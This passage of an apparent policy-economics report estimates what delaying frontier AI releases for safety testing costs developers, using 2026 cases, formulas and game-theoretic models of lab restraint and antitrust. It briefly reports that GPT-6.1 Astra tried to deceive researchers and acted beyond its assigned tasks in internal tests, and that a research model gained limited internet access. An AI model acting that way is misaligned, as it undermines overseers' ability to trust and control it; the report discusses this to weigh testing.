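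OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, first to businesses, so that they could fix weaknesses in their systems (Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026)). It is hard to tell how much earlier the model would have come out without the pause, because other work continued and OpenAI might have held it back for product reasons anyway. Two weeks is a reasonable upper limit for the delay caused by the pause itself, but releasing to businesses first made everyone else wait longer.

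Constellation Research judged in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that OpenAI had fallen behind its rivals' pace of releases by the time Astra launched. Anthropic had released Opus 5 in the meantime. Still, Astra launched only eight weeks after the general release of GPT-5.6, and it was good enough that Mowshowitz named it among the reasons for Anthropic's weak quarter, though it was on sale for only the last four weeks of that quarter.

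OpenAI stopped again on 20 September. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* describes a pause in training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model had gained limited access to the internet. The pause lasted until 1 October and had no immediate effect on what the company could sell. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company launched two new models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, in the same week.

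Sales figures from September therefore can't measure what this pause cost. If OpenAI didn't make up the 11 days, the loss would come months later, when the models it had been training reached customers late. Any loss from Anthropic's decision in November to postpone its next training run would also come months later.

### Did OpenAI postpone GPT-6.1 Astra or cancel it?

On 28 September, news broke that OpenAI would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. In internal tests, the model had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and done things beyond the tasks it was given.

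News organisations disagreed about whether OpenAI had cancelled the launch or delayed it. Gangwar, citing the Wall Street Journal, wrote that the company had cancelled it. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, also reported a cancellation, citing the New York Times. The Associated Press called it a delay in the headline of *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). Hale (2026) used both descriptions, with the headline *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* and a summary saying that GPT-6.1 was expected to face delays.

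Later events suggest that GPT-6.1 was cancelled, since by November OpenAI was selling GPT-6.2 Astra instead. GPT-6.2 presumably used much of the work that had gone into GPT-6.1, so for customers the effect was a delay of about a month in the next improvement to Astra.

This is the only one of the five cases after which a developer's revenue clearly disappointed. OpenAI's revenue had risen from just over $40 billion a year in late August to about $50 billion. In December, Xinhua reported that it had then been flat for two months. GPT-6.1 should have been on sale during those months.

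The delay may not explain all of OpenAI's revenue shortfall. Revenue was nearly 20 per cent below target, which implies a target of about $62 billion and a gap of $12 billion a year. Blaming the delay for the whole gap would put its cost at $2 billion over two months, which is too high because the gap can't have been that wide from the first day. If customers had only been waiting for a better Astra, growth should also have resumed when GPT-6.2 came out, but the model got a muted response. That suggests a problem with OpenAI's products, its prices or the competition that an October launch might not have solved.

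Releasing GPT-6.1 on time would also have had costs. Companies were buying Astra to do long tasks without supervision, and a model that deceives its users or opens apps without permission is a poor fit for that work. After the Hugging Face break-in, another public failure could have driven away customers whom OpenAI kept by waiting. The $2 billion figure is therefore measured against releasing a version of GPT-6.1 that worked properly, which OpenAI didn't have.

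### How close these cases come to a testing delay

The GPT-5.6 release is the closest match to a developer delaying a model for safety testing. OpenAI had a finished model it wanted to sell, and most customers waited 13 days while the company and the government checked it. The main difference is that the White House asked for the delay. Customers could blame the government, and OpenAI's competitors could expect the same treatment, so OpenAI may have lost less goodwill than if it had delayed alone.

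The withdrawal of Fable 5 disrupted customers more than a testing delay of the same length would have. Some had already started to rely on the model and lost it within hours, with no date for its return. If Anthropic had delayed the launch by 19 days, it would have lost similar sales without interrupting anyone's work. More testing might not have prevented the withdrawal, because Anthropic, the US government and outside testers had already spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, and the dispute was largely over whether the weakness that Amazon found mattered.

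With GPT-6.1, the delay came from a bad test result and not from the time the tests took.

In the two cases with usable revenue figures, waiting two or three weeks seems to have cost a few hundred million dollars at most, for companies earning tens of billions a year. Both developers were growing again within a month or two. This supports the view that a good product makes up for lateness more than it supports Dean Ball's fear of losing the best weeks of a model's life. But neither case was a hard test, because each company had a strong older model to sell, and for part of the time the government was holding back the other company's release as well.

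As with ChatGPT's web share, a small permanent loss could go unnoticed amid the ordinary movement in these figures. A one-point drop in Anthropic's 65 per cent share on Vercel's gateway would cut its sales there by about 1.5 per cent. If the withdrawal had permanently cut the company's total revenue by that proportion, it would be losing $1 billion a year at July's revenue rate, several times what it lost while Fable 5 was switched off.

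## An estimate for two weeks, six weeks and six months

If a developer of Anthropic's size delayed a model by two weeks while its rivals did not, it might lose between $0.3 billion and $1.7 billion in revenue. A six-week delay might cost $0.8 billion to $4.4 billion, and a six-month delay $2.7 billion to $10.7 billion. These illustrative figures rely on the speed at which models lose customers on OpenRouter, where switching is unusually easy, and on a guess about how much customers would keep spending on the developer's older models. If every rival waited equally long, the cost would be much smaller.

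### How the loss grows with the length of a delay

Suppose a developer has finished a model and then spends *D* more weeks testing it. Rivals keep improving their own models in the meantime, so the finished model becomes a little less attractive each week whether or not it is on sale. Let its potential market share fall at a weekly rate *d*, and let total spending in the market grow at a weekly rate *g*. The revenue it could earn then falls each week at the rate

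*n* = *d* − *g*

The delay costs the developer everything the model would have earned in its first *D* weeks. After that, the late model earns what it would have been earning by then anyway. As a fraction of the revenue it would have brought in during the year after its planned release date, the loss is

fraction lost = (1 − *e*^(−*nD*)) / (1 − *e*^(−52*n*))

Zhang and colleagues found that a frontier version's share of revenue on OpenRouter falls by about 7 per cent a week, so *d* is 0.07. If the market doesn't grow, *n* is also 0.07. At that rate, a model that starts at $100 million a week earns about $187 million in its first two weeks and $1,391 million in its first year. A developer that misses those two weeks loses 13 per cent of the year's revenue, although they are only 4 per cent of the year.

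Spending on OpenRouter grew about twelvefold in a year, or roughly 0.048 a week, which lowers *n* to 0.022. Revenue is then spread more evenly over the year, and a two-week delay costs 6 per cent of the year's total.

The largest developers fall between these two cases. Zhang and colleagues measured OpenAI's total revenue as roughly tripling each year and Anthropic's as growing about four and a half times. At that pace, a two-week delay would cost about 10 per cent of the model's first-year revenue, a six-week delay about 26 per cent and a 26-week delay about 76 per cent.

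### What the older models go on earning

Those percentages are gross losses. The net loss is smaller, because the developer keeps part of the money through sales of its older models.

A low estimate of the part the developer would keep is 27 per cent, the market share of a typical leading developer in Zhang and colleagues' calculations. This assumes that disappointed customers have no particular loyalty to the developer and choose among the available models in proportion to their popularity.

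For a high estimate, 75 per cent seems reasonable, because OpenAI's revenue just before the general release of GPT-5.6 was about three quarters of its revenue seven weeks later. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI would have grown somewhat without the new model, and some of its customers never used it.

The table shows the fraction of a model's first-year revenue that a one-off delay would cost.

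| Delay | Market growth | Gross loss | Net loss if older models keep 27% | Net loss if older models keep 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | None | 13% | 10% | 3% |
| 2 weeks | Twelvefold a year | 6% | 5% | 2% |
| 6 weeks | None | 35% | 26% | 9% |
| 6 weeks | Twelvefold a year | 18% | 13% | 5% |
| 26 weeks | None | 86% | 63% | 22% |
| 26 weeks | Twelvefold a year | 64% | 47% | 16% |

The 75 per cent column is more believable for two weeks than for six months. Customers need several weeks to move their work to a rival, and many will wait if they expect a better model soon. After six months, the developer's older models are well behind its rivals' and customers have had plenty of time to leave.

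### The loss in dollars

Anthropic's latest published revenue is $17 billion, for the third quarter of 2026. The company doesn't publish revenue for each model, but its pace of releases allows a rough estimate. It released eight frontier versions in the 116 weeks that Zhang and colleagues examined, or one every 14 or 15 weeks. If each version earned all of the company's revenue until the next was released, an average version would earn a little more than one quarter's revenue. The estimates below therefore assume that the delayed model would have earned $17 billion in its first year.

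| Delay | Net revenue lost | As part of the company's annual revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | $0.3 billion to $1.7 billion | 0.4% to 2.4% |
| 6 weeks | $0.8 billion to $4.4 billion | 1.1% to 6.4% |
| 26 weeks | $2.7 billion to $10.7 billion | 4% to 16% |

The top of the two-week range, $1.7 billion, is hard to believe. Anthropic's total revenue is about $2.6 billion every two weeks, so losing $1.7 billion would mean that almost two thirds of its revenue depended on having the new model on time. The interruptions of summer 2026 seem to have cost a few hundred million dollars at most, which fits the bottom of the range much better.

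The $17 billion assumed for one model may also be too high. By August, Fable 5 accounted for only about 11 per cent of what American businesses spent on Anthropic's tools. Delaying a model with that share of spending would cost much less than the table's estimates.

The developer would lose less profit than revenue. If running the model costs 40 per cent of the revenue it brings in, losing $1 billion in sales reduces gross profit by $600 million, provided the developer can use the spare chips for something else.

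### A testing period before every release

If a developer tests every model for two extra weeks, each one reaches the market after rivals have had two more weeks to improve. This multiplies the developer's market share by about *e*^(−*dD*) for as long as the practice lasts. Market growth doesn't affect this factor, because it raises every developer's sales.

If *d* is 0.07, a standing delay of two weeks reduces the developer's market share by 13 per cent, six weeks by 34 per cent and 26 weeks by 84 per cent. A developer with 30 per cent of the market would have about 26 per cent with a two-week delay and 5 per cent with a six-month one.

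These reductions are probably too large for a leading developer. The 7 per cent rate describes a single version of a model, and some of the customers that version loses move to newer models from the same company. For a whole company with 27 per cent of the market, Zhang and colleagues' rule gives a rate of about 4 per cent a week. At that rate, the reduction is 8 per cent for a two-week delay, 21 per cent for six weeks and 64 per cent for six months.

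Even 8 per cent of Anthropic's annual revenue is about $5 billion, far more than a one-off two-week delay would cost. But the calculation assumes that customers care only about timing. Anthropic's typical frontier version came out a week after a rival's, yet Anthropic still led OpenRouter for most of the period.

Running some of the tests alongside product work would also shorten *D*, and the loss with it.

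### What would lower or raise these figures

A delay would cost less if users were more loyal. In role-play, where people get used to a particular character, a frontier version's share of use falls by only about 2.4 per cent a week. At that rate, in a market that isn't growing, a two-week delay would cost 7 per cent of the year's revenue instead of 13, and a six-week delay 19 per cent instead of 35. Programmers switch faster, so the same delays would cost 15 and 39 per cent.

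One-year contracts protect a developer better during a short delay than a long one. If renewals are spread evenly, about 4 per cent of contracts come up for renewal in any two weeks and half in any six months. This is another reason the cost of a long delay may be closer to the top of its range.

A delay could cost more than the formula implies if it pushes back later models. If every later release also comes out two weeks late, the developer loses what it would under a standing delay until it makes up the time.

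The formula also leaves out customers who never come back. Permanently losing even 1 per cent of Anthropic's revenue would cost more each year than the low estimate for a two-week delay.

That omission matters most in a new market. When spending grows faster than a model's share falls, *n* is negative, and the first weeks bring in the smallest part of the year's revenue. If revenue grew by 5 per cent a week, a six-month delay would cost only 21 per cent of the first year's total by this formula. The formula might also give a low cost for Anthropic's delay of the first Claude in 2022, but it leaves out the main danger, which was that people would form habits around another company's chatbot.

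### How likely a failure has to be

If a delay costs *C* and a flawed release would cost the developer *F*, testing breaks even when it lowers the chance of that failure by

*p* = *C* / *F*

The table applies this to the dollar estimates above, for three possible costs of failure. Each entry is the smallest reduction, in percentage points, that would make the delay worthwhile.

| Delay | Failure costs $5 billion | Failure costs $20 billion | Failure costs $100 billion |
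|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 5 to 33 | 1.3 to 8.3 | 0.3 to 1.7 |
| 6 weeks | 15 to 87 | 4 to 22 | 0.8 to 4.4 |
| 26 weeks | 54 to more than 100 | 14 to 53 | 3 to 11 |

These figures are reductions in the chance of failure, and testing lowers that chance only if it finds a fault and the developer then repairs it. If two weeks of tests would catch half of all serious faults, the chance of failure before testing must be at least 2.6 per cent for the tests to lower it by 1.3 percentage points. Six months of testing is very hard to justify this way unless the failure would be ruinous or the model is already known to be dangerous.

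The cost of a failure is harder to estimate than the cost of a delay. If the developer had to withdraw the model soon after launch and spend six months rebuilding it, it would lose about as much revenue as it would from a six-month delay. A two-week test would then pay for itself if it lowered the chance of a withdrawal by 10 to 16 percentage points, depending on market growth. The required reduction would be smaller if the failure also drove customers away from the company's other products or led to lawsuits. The $100 billion that Alphabet lost in market value around the time of Bard's wrong answer isn't a good estimate of *F*, because the shares recovered within two months.

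Amodei (2026) gives a much larger figure in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a badly behaved group of AI agents could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Two weeks of testing would be worth its cost to society if it reduced the risk of $300 billion of harm by only 0.1 to 0.6 percentage points. But a developer that expected to pay for only a tenth of the harm would need a reduction ten times as large for the delay to make commercial sense.

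### Waiting alone and waiting together

The largest part of the estimated loss comes from rivals that keep releasing better models during the delay. If rivals delay too, each developer's older models roughly keep their market share. A shared two-week delay can then cost almost nothing, provided customers spend the same amount on the older models. In the earlier example of two firms racing to release, delaying alone cost about 17 times as much as delaying together.

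A delay shared by all developers can still slow their growth if customers spend more when better models arrive. If new models were the only source of growth, and the largest developers' revenue was multiplying by 3 to 4.5 each year, a two-week delay would leave revenue 4 to 6 per cent below its planned path until developers made up the time. Anthropic would lose $0.1 billion to $0.15 billion in revenue for every two weeks the gap lasted. This is an upper limit, since customers also find new uses for the models they already have.

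Closed developers can also lose market share to open models. If closed developers wait and open ones do not, a closed developer with 27 per cent of the market loses share at about 1 per cent a week, by Zhang and colleagues' rule. The table compares this loss with the loss when one developer waits alone, for a testing period that applies to every release.

| Testing period | Lost share if one developer waits | Lost share if all closed developers wait |
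|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 8% | 2% |
| 6 weeks | 21% | 6% |
| 26 weeks | 64% | 23% |

A six-month wait would therefore be expensive even under a common rule, unless the rule also covered open models. Many of the best open models are Chinese, so an American rule might not apply to their developers.

### What one developer's restraint achieves

A developer that waits alone pays most of the commercial cost and may get only a small part of the safety benefit. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) examines this with a model of three AI labs. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to use for research into stronger models. Faster research improves a lab's chance of winning a large commercial prize but raises the risk of a catastrophe that would ruin all three.

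A lab's chance of winning the prize depends only on when it arrives relative to the other two. If all three labs arrive a month later, each still has one chance in three. If one lab arrives a month later than the others, its chance falls slightly, to just under 32 per cent. If it arrives a year later than them, its chance falls to about 17 per cent.

Gan then calculates how much a month's delay would have to reduce the danger before a lab would accept the delay. Under a rule that binds all three labs, the month has to lower the total hazard (risk added up over time) by 0.25 percentage points. A lab acting for itself needs a reduction of 8.3 points, 33 times as much. Competition for the prize accounts for 7.5 points of the difference. Another 0.5 points arise because each lab counts only a third of the danger it creates.

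In the main scenario, all three labs spend half their computing on this research, and the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent. A rule shared by all three that cuts the research to almost nothing lowers the chance to 6 per cent. If only one lab makes that cut, its rivals reduce their research from 50 to 35 per cent of their computing, and the chance is still 57 per cent. One lab acting alone therefore achieves 27 per cent of the reduction in risk that the shared rule would.

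The direction of this result is more reliable than the numbers. Gan took the 75 per cent starting risk from another group's scenario and set the strength of competition so that labs would choose to spend half their computing on research. If the starting risk is 25 per cent, a lab acting for itself needs a reduction about 7 times as large as a common rule requires, rather than 33 times.

The model also describes the pace of labs' research over several years, not the time they spend testing a finished product. It leaves out customer revenue, and losing that revenue is the main cost of delaying a release. A few weeks of testing can find a fault in the developer's own AI model whatever its rivals do, so a release delay by one developer alone may achieve more of its purpose than a research slowdown by one developer alone.

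In Gan's model, each lab picks one pace and keeps to it. If firms can respond to each other as they go, they may restrain themselves without a rule. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up, pause and resume at any time, while safety research advances at a steady rate. The danger to both grows as the leading firm's technology gets further ahead of safety research. When the shared danger is high, the leader pauses to let safety research catch up, because a disaster would end its own profits too. When the danger is low, the firms race. At intermediate levels either can happen, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

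Most release delays probably belong in the low-danger case. Fudenberg and Koh found, as in their earlier model, that restraint is harder to sustain when firms learn of each other's progress late.

### Whether developers may agree to wait

Developers could make delay much cheaper by agreeing on a shared testing period, but in the United States, an agreement between competitors to hold back products can break antitrust law. Amodei acknowledged in his September essay that some forms of coordination would be "legally challenging" and need government support. He argued that developers would gain time for safety work without losing their commercial advantage if they coordinated their pace.

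Six days after he published it, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI in federal court in California. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) describes the case. The plaintiffs say the companies agreed to slow development, which would make subscriptions less valuable, and they want to represent other subscribers across the country.

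Their main evidence is that Sam Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly supported Amodei's proposals on the day they appeared. They also cite a July statement in which senior staff at several labs described intense pressure not to slow down alone. A court would have to decide whether public support amounts to an agreement. Companies in the same industry often say similar things without having made a deal.

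The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). On their view of the law, a developer may delay alone, which is expensive, but needs the government's help to get its rivals to delay too, which would make the delay cheaper.

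The government's main effort that month, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, did not provide it. President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Musk's AI company and the chip maker Nvidia signed the accord on 29 September. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it is voluntary. Gan describes its four parts: internal controls on what models can do and how they behave, a team that checks those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board.

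The accord contains no penalties and no limit on the speed of development. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Because the accord doesn't create a common delay, a company whose auditor wants two more weeks with a model may have to wait while the others release. *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler, 2026) criticises the accord for letting companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. A thorough company could therefore face longer delays than a careless one.

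Audits may still make AI safer. In Gan's model, raising the share of computing that every lab devotes to safety from 5 to 25 per cent lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 54 per cent. The labs respond by racing faster, because being first is worth as much as before, and this makes the gain smaller than it would otherwise be.

The signatories also promised to meet regularly to set safety standards, and said it might make sense to turn the accord's steps into law. A standard that required the same minimum testing time from everyone would bring the cost of waiting much closer to the cost of a common delay. But if the companies set the standard among themselves, it could raise the same antitrust questions as the alleged agreement to slow down. A law would avoid most of that risk and also bind developers that never signed.
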